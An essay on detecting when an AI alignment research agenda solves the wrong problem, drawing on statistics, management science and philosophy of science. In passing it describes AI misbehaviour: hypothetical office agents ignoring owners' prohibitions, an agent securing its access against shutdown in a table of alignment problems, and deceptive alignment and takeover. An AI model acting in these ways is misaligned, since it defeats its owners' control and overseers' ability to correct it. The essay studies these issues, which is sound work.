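# How to Detect That an Alignment Research Agenda Is Solving the Wrong Problem

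## What it means to solve the wrong problem

AI alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue what people intend, or at least not act against it. AI developers, universities, government institutes and independent groups all do it. The systems are mostly large neural networks. They learn their behavior from data, and no programmer writes the rules they follow, so their builders cannot find out by reading the code how a system will act in a new situation.

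An alignment research agenda consists of a goal, a problem that researchers believe stands in the way of the goal, and a line of methods for solving that problem. For example, the goal might be that AI agents doing office work on a company's computers never take an action their owner would forbid. A research group studies some incidents and decides the problem is that agents do forbidden things because they misread vague instructions. Its method is to train models on vague instructions paired with explanations of what the writer meant, and it measures progress by the share of new instructions that a model interprets correctly.

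Now suppose that the agents understood their instructions but disobeyed them because their training had rewarded finishing tasks. The method may still raise the score from 60 to 95 percent, and other laboratories may reproduce the result, while the agents go on doing what their owners forbid. The research answers the question the group asked, but the mistake is in the framing, meaning the statement of the problem and the assumptions that make it look like the right one. Statisticians have called this an "error of the third kind" since 1957.

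### The error of the third kind

Statistics textbooks describe two kinds of error in testing a null hypothesis, which is usually the hypothesis that some difference or effect does not exist. A Type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and a Type II error is failing to reject one that is false. *Accounting for Errors When Using Systems Approaches* (Adams and Hester, 2013) gives a medical example, in which a Type I error is diagnosing a disease the patient does not have and a Type II error is missing one the patient does have.

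In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957) described a third kind of error, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Kimball was a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and he drew his examples mostly from his own experience advising scientists. He admitted that the definition sounded almost ludicrous, but he thought nearly all consultants had made the error at least occasionally.

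In his first example, an engineer studying corrosion wanted to know how the sizes of some particles were distributed. The engineer was willing to assume a normal distribution, or bell curve, but his method could not detect particles with a diameter below 0.7. He took nineteen measurements to a statistician, starting with 25.6, 7.1 and 5.1 and ending with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance of the distribution behind them. The statistician was busy, so he gave the engineer a reprint of his own paper on truncated normal distributions, which are bell curves with one end cut off, and both men were satisfied.

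The engineer started on the calculation and found that one of his statistics lay far outside the range of a table he needed for the next step. He checked his arithmetic, found no mistake, and reluctantly went back to the statistician. In the longer conversation that followed, the statistician realized that the nineteen numbers were not a sample of particles. The engineer had used the sedimentation method, in which the material is mixed into a liquid and left to settle while someone measures how the concentration falls at a given level. Large particles sink faster than small ones, so the elapsed time determines a diameter, and the measurement gives the percentage of particles larger than that diameter. The nineteen numbers were the diameters, and the data were the corresponding percentages. These called for a different technique, probit analysis, in which the missing small particles were only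 a minor nuisance. A clue was already on the sheet, where the last ten numbers fall from 1.6 to 0.7 in even steps of 0.1, as settings on a scale would but measured particles would not.

Kimball does not explain why the table failed, but it is easy to work out from the numbers he printed. When a normal distribution loses its lower end, the standard deviation of the values above the cutoff can never exceed their average distance from it. The engineer's numbers lie on average 2.8 above the cutoff of 0.7 but have a standard deviation of about 5.5, so they don't look like any truncated normal distribution. He caught the error because of when he happened to take his first readings. If he had taken them later, the three largest numbers would have been missing, the average distance would have been 1.1, and the standard deviation would have been about 1.0. The method would then probably have returned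 a meaningless mean and variance, and he would have had no reason to go back.

### Other errors with the same name

The term "error of the third kind" was not new in 1957, and it has never settled on one meaning. Mosteller (1948), in *A k-Sample Slippage Test for an Extreme Population*, proposed a test for whether one of several populations has slipped to the right of the others, that is, has larger values. The researcher picks the sample that contains the largest observation and counts how many of its observations exceed everything in the other samples. If all $k$ populations are identical, and the samples are large and of equal size, the probability of a count of $r$ or more is about $k^{1-r}$, which is one in 27 for three populations and a count of four. For Mosteller, an error of the third kind was correctly rejecting the hypothesis that the populations are identical, but for the wrong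 reason, because the chosen sample did not come from the population with the largest values.

In 1960 the psychologist Henry Kaiser used the name "Type III error" for errors of direction. For example, a researcher correctly concludes that a drug changes blood pressure, but reports that the drug lowers it when it actually raises it. Wuensch (2005), in *Controlling Type III Errors*, considers this so improbable in most circumstances that researchers can ignore it when they plan a study.

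Both of these errors occur inside a statistical test, and anyone who accepts its assumptions can calculate how often they will occur. Kimball's error occurs earlier, when someone decides what to test. Public-health researchers later adapted the idea to studies that explain why certain individuals fall ill when the question was why a whole population does. From here on, "Type III error" refers only to Kimball's sense, because the other doesn't bear on research agendas.

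Kimball blamed the error on poor communication. In his stories the client more or less knows the right problem, and a longer talk would have brought it out. With an open research question, there may be no client who knows. The management theorists Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, widened the idea to fit such situations. They located the error in the choice of how to represent the problem, and defined it as the probability that someone has solved the wrong problem instead of the right one. They proposed to study it by varying how one conceives of a situation and seeing how that probability changes.

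A story from Kilmann and Mitroff (1979), in *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, illustrates a change of representation. The guests of a large hotel complained about long waits for the elevators. An engineer advised the manager to speed up the elevators or install more, either of which would be very expensive. A consultant with a background in psychology suggested that the guests were bored, and that mirrors beside the elevator doors would give them something to do. The manager put up mirrors and the flood of complaints stopped. Comparing faster elevators with additional ones would not have led anyone to this solution. Kilmann and Mitroff liken choosing between the two diagnoses to choosing a whole decision tree, whereas ordinary errors concern the choice of a branch on a tree already chosen.

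The literature makes only modest claims about computing the probability that defines this error. Mitroff and Bonoma (1978), in *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, explain that the calculation starts from a decision maker's own beliefs about two rival sets of assumptions. The result is how much someone who began by believing one viewpoint should doubt the other. Kilmann and Mitroff say that no statistic identifies the correct definition of a problem and that only subjective estimates are possible. Adams and Hester, who treat formulation, analysis and solution as stages in a series, call the Type I and Type II probabilities straightforward but warn that the others may be hard to estimate.

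A Type I error rate exists because the null hypothesis fixes what the data would look like over many repetitions. Nobody repeats the choice of a research problem many times under the same conditions. The list of rival problems is also open-ended, and a problem that nobody has thought of gets no probability. The 1974 definition is therefore of little use as a quantity to calculate, and is best read as a reminder that a group should hold its framing with some doubt and compare it with a rival. Mitroff and Silvers (2009), in *Dirty Rotten Strategies*, similarly argue that people can never be sure they are working on the wrong problem, but that definite signals can alert them to the possibility.

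### Why success hides the error

A group can have the right problem or the wrong one, and it can solve its problem or fail to. That makes four cases.

| | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| **Right problem** | Scores rise and the goal comes nearer. | Scores stall and the goal comes no nearer. |
| **Wrong problem** | Scores rise and the goal comes no nearer. | Scores stall and the goal comes no nearer. |

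The table leaves out flukes. Kimball mentions that someone could solve the wrong problem incorrectly and, by luck, reach the correct answer to the right one. Something similar could occur with the office agents if training on vague instructions happened to make them more cautious in general.

When scores stall, a group at least knows it is in trouble, though not whether the problem is wrong or merely hard. People ask questions, funders grow impatient, and somebody proposes a different approach. None of this happens when a group solves the wrong problem, because its scores are an internal metric, a measure of success that the framing itself defines, and they look just as good as they would if the problem were the right one. For the office agents, the share of correctly interpreted instructions reaches 95 percent whether or not misreading caused the trouble. The group can distinguish the two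 cases only by measuring the goal separately, here by counting forbidden actions.

Such measurements are less common than one might expect. Kilmann and Mitroff divide a consultant's work into five steps, the last of which is to check whether the original trouble persists after the solution has been carried out. They cite an estimate that fewer than 10 percent of organizational development programs include any evaluation. The check is not conclusive, because if the trouble persists, the diagnosis may have been wrong, the organization may have carried out a good solution badly, or a new problem may have arisen in the meantime.

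All this distorts the record we can learn from. Kimball pointed out that an error of the third kind becomes known only if somebody corrects it, and he supposed that for each corrected error there must be many that no one will ever hear about. Chance played a large part in exposing the errors in his own cases. In one, a researcher telephoned a statistician friend to ask how to compare two correlation coefficients, and the friend gave him a method for independent coefficients. Some time later they met at a seminar, and their conversation revealed that the coefficients had a variable in common and came from the same observations, so the method did not apply.

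In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* (1994), the statistician David Hand describes two groups that analyzed the same figures on depression among women in south-east London. Both asked whether a severe life event and the lack of an intimate relationship interact in causing depression. One group compared differences and found an interaction, because the event raised the proportion of depressed women by 29 percentage points among those without an intimate relationship and by 10 points among the others. The other group compared ratios and found no interaction, because the event multiplied the proportion by about eleven in both cases. Neither group had settled what it meant by "interaction". The contradiction between their results exposed this, but Hand remarks that normally only one of the two analyses is done.

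Any catalog of Type III errors is therefore a biased sample, because it contains only errors that were exposed by an impossible number, a talkative friend or a competing team. Readers can learn from it what a detectable error looks like, but not how common Type III errors are or whether the undetected ones showed the same signs.

### What makes a problem wrong

A problem is wrong only relative to what the investigator wants to know. Hand illustrates this with a trial that compares radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after 30 days on a sensitizing drug. If the first group starts radiotherapy at once, the trial shows which treatment a clinic should offer. If the first group also waits 30 days, the groups differ only in the drug, so the trial shows what the drug does. Hand calls both questions legitimate, but the answer to one may not help with the other.

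The same data can support opposite conclusions. In another of Hand's examples, two cars of one type get 1 and 4 miles per gallon, and two cars of a second type get 2 each. The first type is better on average miles per gallon, 2.5 against 2.0, but the second is better on average gallons per mile, 0.5 against 0.625. Which calculation to use depends on what the driver wants. A driver with a fixed distance to cover should probably use the second.

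"Wrong problem" is short for "wrong problem for this goal". The hotel's mirrors were a good answer because the manager wanted the complaints to stop. In a hospital, where elevators carry patients to surgery, the engineer would have been working on the right problem and the psychologist on the wrong one. Nobody can therefore show that an agenda is solving the wrong problem without first stating its goal. This dependence on the goal also means that several complaints that sound the same are different.

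Solving the wrong problem can mean pursuing the wrong goal. Mitroff and Silvers criticize the American health-care industry for striving to be the most technologically advanced in the world while failing to ensure top-quality care for the largest number of people. If the industry's goal was good care for as many people as possible, evidence about patients can show that it chose the wrong problem. If it wanted advanced technology for its own sake, its critics disagree with it about values, and no measurement will settle that. Someone who thinks office agents should answer to the public rather than to their owners also disagrees with the research group about values.

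Another complaint is that the problem is minor. If vague instructions cause only one in fifty forbidden actions, solving that problem still brings the goal a little nearer, and the sensible response is to spend less on it. The economist Howard Raiffa warned analysts against writing impeccable treatises on minor side issues, but he also saw how easily this complaint can be taken too far. In *Policy Analysis*, Raiffa (1982) recalls a reasonable talk on where New York City should put its firehouses. A critic objected that the real problem was preventing fires, which depended on the state of the housing. Others traced the problem to the distribution of income and the economic system. They may all have been right, but well-placed firehouses would still have put out fires sooner. There is always a larger problem, so a critic who calls the smaller one wrong has to show that solving it would bring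 the goal no nearer.

Finally, a group can work on the right problem but take too long to solve it. Raiffa joked in 1968 that solving the right problem too late was a candidate for an error of the fourth kind. In alignment, this would happen if a group finished a sound method for training office agents to respect prohibitions after companies had already given control of their computers to agents trained without it. That group would have needed an earlier start or a faster method rather than a better framing of the problem.

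## Writing down the problem an agenda assumes

The research group in the office example assumed that agents do forbidden things because they misread vague instructions. If nobody writes that assumption down, nobody will compare it with the incidents, and a colleague who doubts it has nothing definite to object to. So the first step in detecting a wrong problem is to state the assumption precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.

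Management researchers call this work problem formulation. Baer, Dirks and Nickerson (2012), in *Microfoundations of Strategic Problem Formulation*, define it as a team's effort to translate a symptom or web of symptoms into alternative statements of the problem. These must be clear enough about causes for people to start looking for solutions. The definition was written for companies with symptoms such as falling profits, but it also suits a research agenda because it separates what people observed from what they think caused it. The office group went straight from some incidents to a supposed cause, "vague instructions".

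### A one-page form

A group can put its framing on one page by writing down six things in order.

1. The goal, as an outcome in the world. The office group would write that agents never take an action their owner would forbid. "Agents interpret instructions correctly" would not do, because it already contains a diagnosis.
2. The symptoms that prompted the work, with the evidence for each. Here the group lists the incidents and describes what the agents did, leaving out why.
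3. The problem that supposedly causes the symptoms. The agents misread vague instructions.
4. The assumptions that link solving this problem to reaching the goal. The office group assumes that most forbidden actions follow a misreading, and that an agent that reads an instruction correctly will obey it.
5. The internal metric. The group uses the share of new instructions that a model interprets correctly.
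6. At least two rival formulations, each with a different cause for the same symptoms. One rival is that training rewarded agents for finishing tasks, so they understand prohibitions and disobey them. Another is that the agents hold passwords and permissions they don't need, so that ordinary slips turn into forbidden actions.

The rule of listing symptoms before causes comes from a procedure that Baer and colleagues designed for teams. Working alone, each member first lists symptoms, with evidence. The members then take turns reading out one symptom at a time until none are left, and discuss each one until everyone agrees to keep or drop it. During this phase, a facilitator forbids discussion of causes or solutions. The team then repeats these steps for causes, still without discussing solutions, and sends both lists to people outside the team, who add whatever is missing.

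The procedure bans solutions because every solution implies a formulation of the problem, so whoever proposes one first narrows the discussion to problems it would solve. In experiments, groups tend to talk mainly about what everyone already knows, and writing individually guards against this. The procedure is so far a well-argued proposal. Baer and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that it has helped several organizations, but they don't report that evidence, and they call for proper studies.

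The list of symptoms might have been enough for the office group. Suppose it contained forty incidents, and the owner had plainly stated the prohibition in twenty-five of them. Misreading vague instructions can't explain those incidents.

At least one of the rivals should come from someone with different training. Baer and colleagues cite a 1958 study by Dearborn and Simon, in which executives looked at the same data about a company. Of those in sales, 83 percent named sales as the most important problem, compared with 29 percent of the others.

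### Judging a set of formulations

Baer and colleagues advise against judging a formulation by the decisions that come out of it, because a decision can turn out well or badly for reasons unrelated to the formulation, such as how people carried it out. They also reject acceptability to senior management as a criterion, since people would then keep unwelcome formulations to themselves. At an AI company, an unwelcome formulation might be that agents misbehave because the company releases them too early.

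Their criterion is comprehensiveness, the extent to which a team has found relevant alternative formulations. A formulation is relevant if it describes a mechanism that produces at least one of the symptoms. A new formulation makes the set more comprehensive if it explains a symptom the others leave out, or gives a different explanation for one they already cover. Ten variations on "the instructions were vague" would add very little.

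Comprehensiveness differs from completeness, which is the share of possible formulations that a group has found. Nobody knows how many formulations are possible for a complex problem, and the number may be unknowable, so a group can never show that its list is complete, only that it has looked further than its first idea. Baer and colleagues assume that a more comprehensive set is more likely to contain the root cause, but they say it doesn't guarantee this.

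One part of their definition is too strict for research. They exclude any formulation whose mechanism would also produce symptoms outside the list. For example, if office agents misread vague instructions, they should also make harmless mistakes, such as booking the wrong meeting room. If the list contains no such mistakes, they would reject the formulation, even though the mistakes may have happened without anyone recording them. It makes more sense to treat the missing symptom as a prediction and look for it.

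A group should expect to fill in the form more than once. Lyles (1981), in *Formulating strategic problems*, analyzed 33 case histories from large American companies. According to Baer and colleagues' account of the study, 75 percent of the problems that went through problem solving had to go back to formulation. Lyles and Mitroff (1984), in *The Impact of Socio-Political Influences On Strategic Problem Formulation*, add that defining a problem could take several years, and that many organizations settled on an early definition that they later had to reassess. Going back to formulation does not prove that the next formulation was better. The other 25 percent presumably include both problems that managers got right the first time and errors that nobody noticed.

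### Whether there is a right formulation

Writing about social policy in 1973, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that some problems have no definitive formulation. They called these problems "wicked" and wrote that the formulation of such a problem "is the problem" (quoted by Baer and colleagues).

The reasoning is that what someone needs to know to describe a problem depends on how they mean to solve it, so nobody can collect all the relevant facts before choosing a direction. *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"* (von Hippel and von Krogh, 2015) gives the example of a car that won't start because its battery is dead. The battery is dead because the alternator, which recharges it, has a broken belt. The belt was far past its service life because the owner skipped the recommended maintenance. One could then ask why the manufacturer chose a belt that wears out.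 One could also ask why the owner needs the car, learn that there is a meeting in the city, and suggest taking the train or phoning in. An engineer who wants to redesign the alternator needs technical drawings, while someone who only wants to get the owner to the meeting needs a train timetable.

If Rittel and Webber are right, a group should stop looking for a single right formulation. The dead battery, the broken belt and the skipped maintenance are all real causes, and fixing each helps for a different length of time. But a formulation can still be wrong. If the owner had blamed an empty fuel tank, adding fuel would not have started the car. As with New York's firehouses, a formulation is wrong only if solving the problem it names would not bring the group closer to its goal, and several formulations can be right at once.

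Wicked problems are even harder to formulate when people have different goals. Von Hippel and von Krogh mention national forests, where some visitors want to ride motor vehicles and others want quiet. The two groups may not accept any common formulation of the problem, because they share no criterion for a good solution. An alignment group in a similar position can still fill in the form, but it has to state on the first line whose goal it has adopted.

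### The wrong level of analysis

A group can correctly identify a cause, with excellent evidence, and still be explaining the wrong thing. Schwartz and Carpenter (1999), in *The right answer for the wrong question*, use the term Type III error for studying why individuals within a population differ when the question is why populations or time periods differ. Using homelessness, obesity and infant mortality as examples, they conclude that the consequences of this error depend on how the causes of the two kinds of difference are related.

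Obesity shows that what explains differences between people may not explain a change over time. Anderson, Butcher and Schanzenbach report that 5 percent of American children were obese in the early 1970s, and that the share roughly tripled over the next three decades. Genes help explain why some people are heavier than others, but a population's genes change very little in thirty years. Laura Kurtzman, of the University of California, San Francisco, describes a study of 29 gene variants associated with obesity in Americans born between 1900 and 1958. The variants did not become more common over time, yet average body mass index rose even among people with few of them. Even flawless research on these variants could therefore fail to explain the rise.

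Suppose a town has 100 households and 90 homes. Thirty households are at risk of homelessness because poverty, illness or addiction puts them last in line for housing, and ten of them become homeless. A researcher who compares homeless households with housed ones will find that poverty and illness predict homelessness very well, and other researchers will confirm the result. The town therefore pays for treatment and support, and fifteen of the thirty households are no longer at risk. Ten households are still homeless, because the town still has only 90 homes. For each household that remains at risk, the chance of homelessness has risen from one in three to two in three.

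The arithmetic follows a model by O'Flaherty (2002), in *"Causes" of Homelessness*. If $H$ is the shortfall in homes and $m$ is the number at risk, the number of homeless is

$$h = \min(H, m).$$

In this model, people who are not at risk never become homeless. When homes run short, they move in with relatives or find some other way to cope.

| Homes | Shortfall | Households at risk | Homeless |
|---|---|---|---|
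| 90 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 90 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 95 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| 90 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Five new homes cut homelessness in half when thirty households are at risk, but they change nothing when only five are, and further treatment would help instead. So the word "homelessness" isn't enough to identify which level is the wrong one. That depends on whether the number of households at risk or the shortfall of homes is smaller. O'Flaherty thinks the shortfall is smaller in most American cities, because far more people are very poor or severely mentally ill than are homeless.

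O'Flaherty built the model to explain a puzzle in the research. Studies that compared cities almost always found that rents mattered and poverty did not, while studies that compared individuals found the opposite. He shows that the two kinds of study would give different estimates even with infinitely large samples. A research group that has chosen the wrong level of analysis can't correct the mistake by collecting more data of the same kind.

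The office group could make the same mistake. It might correctly find that vague instructions lead to forbidden actions more often than clear ones do. But all the agents in its study went through training that rewarded finishing tasks, so comparing them with each other could not reveal what that training did. Rose (1985) argued in *Sick individuals and sick populations* that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to a necessary cause of a disease, comparing the sick with the healthy will only identify markers of susceptibility. To see the effect of training, the group would need agents trained differently. Studies of single agents could likewise miss causes that arise from interactions among agents.

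A critic who shows that an agenda has misidentified the cause of a trend still has to show that its remedy won't work. In *When Population Health Science Goes Wrong, Part 2* (2015), Sandro Galea, dean of Boston University School of Public Health, claims that getting more people to exercise would not reduce obesity in a population, because the environment drives it. That doesn't follow, because more exercise could help reverse the rise in obesity even if lack of exercise played no part in causing it.

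### Six problems called "alignment"

For many agendas, the third line of the form would read "AI alignment". *The Problem With the Word "Alignment"* (Grietzer, 2024), an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, distinguishes six problems that people in the field call by that name. The table lists shortened versions of the six, each with an invented example of how an office agent could fail at it.

| | Problem | Example of failure |
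|---|---|---|
| P1 | Avoiding takeover by AI agents that have come to pursue ends of their own | An agent secures its access so that nobody can shut it down. |
| P2 | Making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people | Nobody can find out why an agent deleted a file. |
| P3 | Making AIs good at the tasks that users or designers specify | An agent files a report in the wrong format. |
| P4 | Making AI strengthen human agency instead of eroding it | Employees approve whatever an agent proposes and forget how to judge it. |
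| P5 | Getting advanced agents to learn a human utility function, a scale that ranks outcomes by how much people value them | An agent misjudges what its owner would want in a case that no rule covers. |
| P6 | Making AI lead to good outcomes for society in the long term | Agents obey their owners, who use them to defraud customers. |

These problems belong on different lines of the form. P6 is a goal. P2 and P5 are usually problems that someone believes stand in the way of a goal. P1 can be either, because preventing a takeover is the main goal for some researchers and one condition of a good future for others. Even problems that sound similar can differ. When a reader of the essay asked how P1 differs from P4, one reply was that someone could try to prevent a takeover while accepting AIs that keep people happy but leave them no autonomy.

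According to Grietzer, anyone who calls one of the six problems "the" alignment problem is assuming a whole theory of how it relates to the other five without stating it. His example is a long-running quarrel over P3. Many mainstream AI researchers count steady progress on P3 as alignment work, while researchers who worry about catastrophic risk dismiss it as ordinary product improvement under a safer-sounding name. He suggests that both sides say how they think progress on P3 affects P1, which belongs on the fourth line of the form. They could investigate that question, but not whether P3 deserves the word "alignment".

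### The form filled in for value learning

Grietzer also examines in detail an agenda he calls the Berkeley Model, after work at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 2010s. He says its assumptions have since lost ground in technical research but still shape discussions of strategy. In this view, P5 is the key to all the others, because an AI that has learned human values is safe and an agent without them will try to take over. His description is enough to fill in the form.

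| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Advanced AI leads to a good future and does not take over. |
| Symptoms | Mainly forecasts: AIs capable of general planning will probably emerge, and they will tend to seek power. |
| Problem | AI agents lack a human utility function. |
| Assumptions | An agent that has learned human values will act on them. A method for giving an AI values works whatever the values are. The social and economic setting matters little. |
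| Internal metric | How well a model completes complex ethical statements. |
| First rival | Models can learn what people value, but training does not make them care about it. |
| Second rival | Market and political pressures lead companies and states to use controllable AI against the public interest. |

The metric comes from Grietzer, who mentions it as something one could measure. The two rivals come from his objections.

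Writing the problem down this way makes the weak points easy to find. The symptoms are mostly predictions, so a group can't wait to see whether they stop, as the hotel manager did with the complaints. The metric can't distinguish the agenda's own formulation from the first rival, because a model that understands human values but doesn't care about them would complete ethical statements just as well. Grietzer argues this point using the literature on deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI behaves well only to hide its goals.

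He also argues that value learning may not be necessary, since people treat their friends with care without fully knowing what those friends want from life. This argument is weaker because friends already have a lot in common, including human bodies and usually much of a culture, and an AI might have to learn what friends can take for granted.

The second rival requires AI that people can control, as Grietzer acknowledges, so it can explain how the future could go badly without a takeover, but it can't explain a takeover. It is a real rival for a group that mentions a good future in its first line, but a group that only wants to prevent a takeover can reasonably leave it out and look for another.

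All this depends on a critic's account of the agenda, which may misrepresent it. One reader commented that the essay felt like an accidental straw man of the Berkeley Model. The remedy is for the agenda's proponents to write the first five lines themselves and for outsiders to supply the rivals.

### When the solution comes first

Von Hippel and von Krogh object to formulating a problem first because, in their view, people often discover a need and its solution together. In 1970 Bernard Sadow, who worked for a luggage company, was not looking for a solution to anything when he carried two heavy suitcases through an airport and saw a worker rolling a machine on a wheeled platform. He told his wife that this was what luggage needed. Back at work he took the casters off a wardrobe trunk, mounted them on a suitcase and pulled it with a strap.

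They add that fixing a problem statement takes effort and rules out solutions. A firm that asks for a cheaper way to make chemical X will not hear that a different production process could do without X. In another study, von Hippel and Tyre examined two new machines that engineers had built to fixed specifications. Both failed repeatedly in the factory, most often because the specifications left out facts about where they would be used.

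The evidence for the broader thesis is thin. Von Hippel and von Krogh say they can offer only illustrative examples, and that people should reject the idea if studies don't find the practice. They expect searching for ready-made pairs to do well when needs are complex and many different pairs would be worth having. They think formulating the problem first may be more efficient when technical, organizational or time constraints leave only a small part of the possible needs worth serving.

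How quickly someone can test a pair also matters for research agendas. Sadow only had to pull his suitcase. Similarly, if engineers have a tool for finding out why an AI agent deleted a file, they can try it the next time a file is deleted and keep it if it helps. But nobody can test a method for preventing a takeover by future AI on the event it should prevent. Its inventors have to rely on an argument that it addresses the right cause, and that argument needs a formulation of the problem.

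A group that already has a promising technique can still use the form by starting with the metric and working back to the goal before it commits years of work. It should also leave the problem statement open to change. Von Hippel and von Krogh quote the management researcher Roger Volkema, who warned that people seldom reformulate a problem once they have started on it, because changing a decision takes much more information than making one. He concluded that people should look for the best formulation at the start. Von Hippel and von Krogh would rather treat the statement as disposable, as friends do when one suggests dinner and the other suggests skating instead.

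## Telling a wrong problem from a method that has not worked yet

Suppose the office group has spent five years teaching models to interpret vague instructions, and its agents still do things their owners forbid. A critic says the group chose the wrong problem. The group replies that the problem is hard and asks for five more years. The record doesn't strongly favor either side, because one would expect a long failure from either a wrong problem or a right problem that is hard.

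### What a failed test leaves open

The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in the early twentieth century why we can conclude so little from a failure. Deriving a prediction from a hypothesis always requires other assumptions, about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

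The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes one of Duhem's examples, Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. Light should travel faster in water than in air if it consists of particles, as Newton thought, and more slowly if it consists of waves. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem denied that this refuted the particle theory, because the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water acts on the particles. He thought physicists could have kept the particle theory and changed those assumptions if they had cared to.

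Suppose the office group puts its trained model to work and the number of forbidden actions does not fall. The group expected a fall because it assumed that misreading causes forbidden actions. But it also assumed that the training improved how agents read real instructions as well as test ones, that the company had actually switched to the new model, that staff counted forbidden actions the same way before and after, and that the agents did not get riskier work in the meantime. Only the assumption about misreading belongs to the framing, and the result could be explained by any of the others being false.

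In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, which is why philosophers speak of the Duhem–Quine thesis. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street and sees none can drop the belief, or decide that they are on another street or even hallucinating. Quine concluded that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough others.

*Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), by the philosopher Larry Laudan, gives a reason to doubt that a group could reasonably defend any framing forever. It disputes the dire conclusions that some people draw from underdetermination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, Quine is right that people can bring themselves to keep any belief, but nobody has shown that doing so would always be reasonable. The entry adds, on Quine's behalf, that our standards of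 reasonableness are beliefs too, so they are also open to revision.

A research group does not have to settle that dispute to check the other assumptions one at a time, by confirming which model the company runs and recounting the forbidden actions. Each assumption that holds up leaves fewer possible causes of the failure. There is no rule for predicting which assumption will turn out to be wrong. Astronomers who explained a planet's odd orbit by an unseen planet were right about Neptune but wrong about Vulcan.

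### Anomalies, patches and rivals

An anomaly is an observation that people using a framing did not expect and cannot easily explain within it. Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, doubted that anomalies alone ever make scientists give up a paradigm, his word for the theories, methods and model solutions that a field shares. He noted that every paradigm always has anomalies, that scientists resolve most of them eventually, and that anyone who examined each one would get little done. He thought there was probably no general answer to why some anomalies lead to a crisis, but he suggested, among other things, that an anomaly matters more when it blocks an important practical use, as errors in astronomy did for people designing calendars.

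According to Kuhn, a scientific revolution begins when part of a community comes to feel that the paradigm no longer works well in an area that the paradigm itself opened up. A group reviewing its own agenda should take such a feeling seriously, but it is weak evidence, because researchers can get discouraged even when the problem is the right one, or stay optimistic for years when it isn't.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a standard that did not depend on anyone's mood. In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he proposed judging a whole research program, meaning a series of theories with a common "hard core" that its supporters agree not to question. Around the core is a "protective belt" of other assumptions, which they change when a test fails. For the office group, the core is the claim that misreading causes forbidden actions, and the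 belt includes the training data, the model's size and the method for scoring its answers.

Lakatos calls a research program progressive if each revision predicts an unexpected fact and such predictions at least occasionally turn out to be true. He calls it degenerating if the revisions only accommodate known facts or their new predictions keep failing.

William Prout's theory of atomic weights, published in 1815, shows how long a good research program can go on failing. Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements were whole numbers. Measurements disagreed, with chlorine's weight, for instance, coming out near 35.5. His followers blamed impure samples and kept improving their purification methods, but some anomalies remained. In 1860 Jean Stas declared the theory unfounded. The fault lay in an unstated assumption that chemical methods can always separate two pure elements.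 Ernest Rutherford's school dropped that assumption after 1910. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights near 35 and 37, which behave almost identically in chemical reactions. As Lakatos notes, the decisive step came from a distant field, and Prout's supporters would probably not have found it by themselves.

Niels Bohr's theory of the atom did very well after 1913 and then began to collect patches. For molecules made of two atoms, it predicted spectral lines at frequencies proportional to

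$$(m+1)^2 - m^2 = 2m + 1,$$

which for $m = 0, 1, 2, 3$ gives 1, 3, 5 and 7. Measurements contradicted this, so Bohr's followers replaced $m^2$ with $m(m+1)$. The formula became

$$(m+1)(m+2) - m(m+1) = 2(m+1),$$

which gives 2, 4, 6 and 8. The new formula fitted the data, but nothing in Bohr's theory explained why it should. Wave mechanics, a rival program that started in 1924, later explained such patches and also predicted facts that were new. So a patch can be correct and still be a bad sign, if the program that needs it could not have produced it.

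Lakatos thought a degenerating program should be condemned only when a rival explains its past successes and goes on to predict more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) questions whether he applied this to every case, since he seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism, which he considered degenerating, without another theory of the fate of capitalism. A research group has even more freedom to stop working on a problem without an alternative explanation for the forbidden actions, but it will need such an explanation before it can choose a better problem.

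A more serious difficulty in applying Lakatos to research agendas is that he asked only whether a program discovers new facts. A group with a practical goal also has to ask whether those facts bring the goal nearer. The office group might unexpectedly discover that models misread polite instructions more often, and then confirm it in ten languages. Its program would be progressive by Lakatos's standard, but the agents would still do what their owners forbid. Such progress is evidence of good science, but it can't show that the group chose the right problem.

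### How long to wait

Paul Feyerabend objected in the same volume that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. He argued that Lakatos's standard has no practical force without a time limit, and that any limit would be arbitrary: "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

For example, in 1974 Peter Urbach judged, with Lakatos's encouragement, that the program explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Lakatos describes the environmental program as spectacularly vindicated.

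Lakatos replied to Feyerabend by separating appraisal from advice. In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), he limited the philosopher's rules to judging existing solutions. He allowed people to keep working on a degenerating program as long as they admitted its poor record. Feyerabend answered that this was like a state whose police can call people criminals but never arrest anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry found no developed answer in Lakatos's surviving letters and regards the problem as still open.

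Feyerabend was right that Lakatos's standard implies no general time limit. But a research group only has to decide about one agenda, and it can set a limit based on when it needs the results and how bad it would be to drop the agenda by mistake. Lakatos's demand for an honest record is also more useful than Feyerabend allowed, because funders can act on a published list of failed predictions even if philosophers use it only for appraisal.

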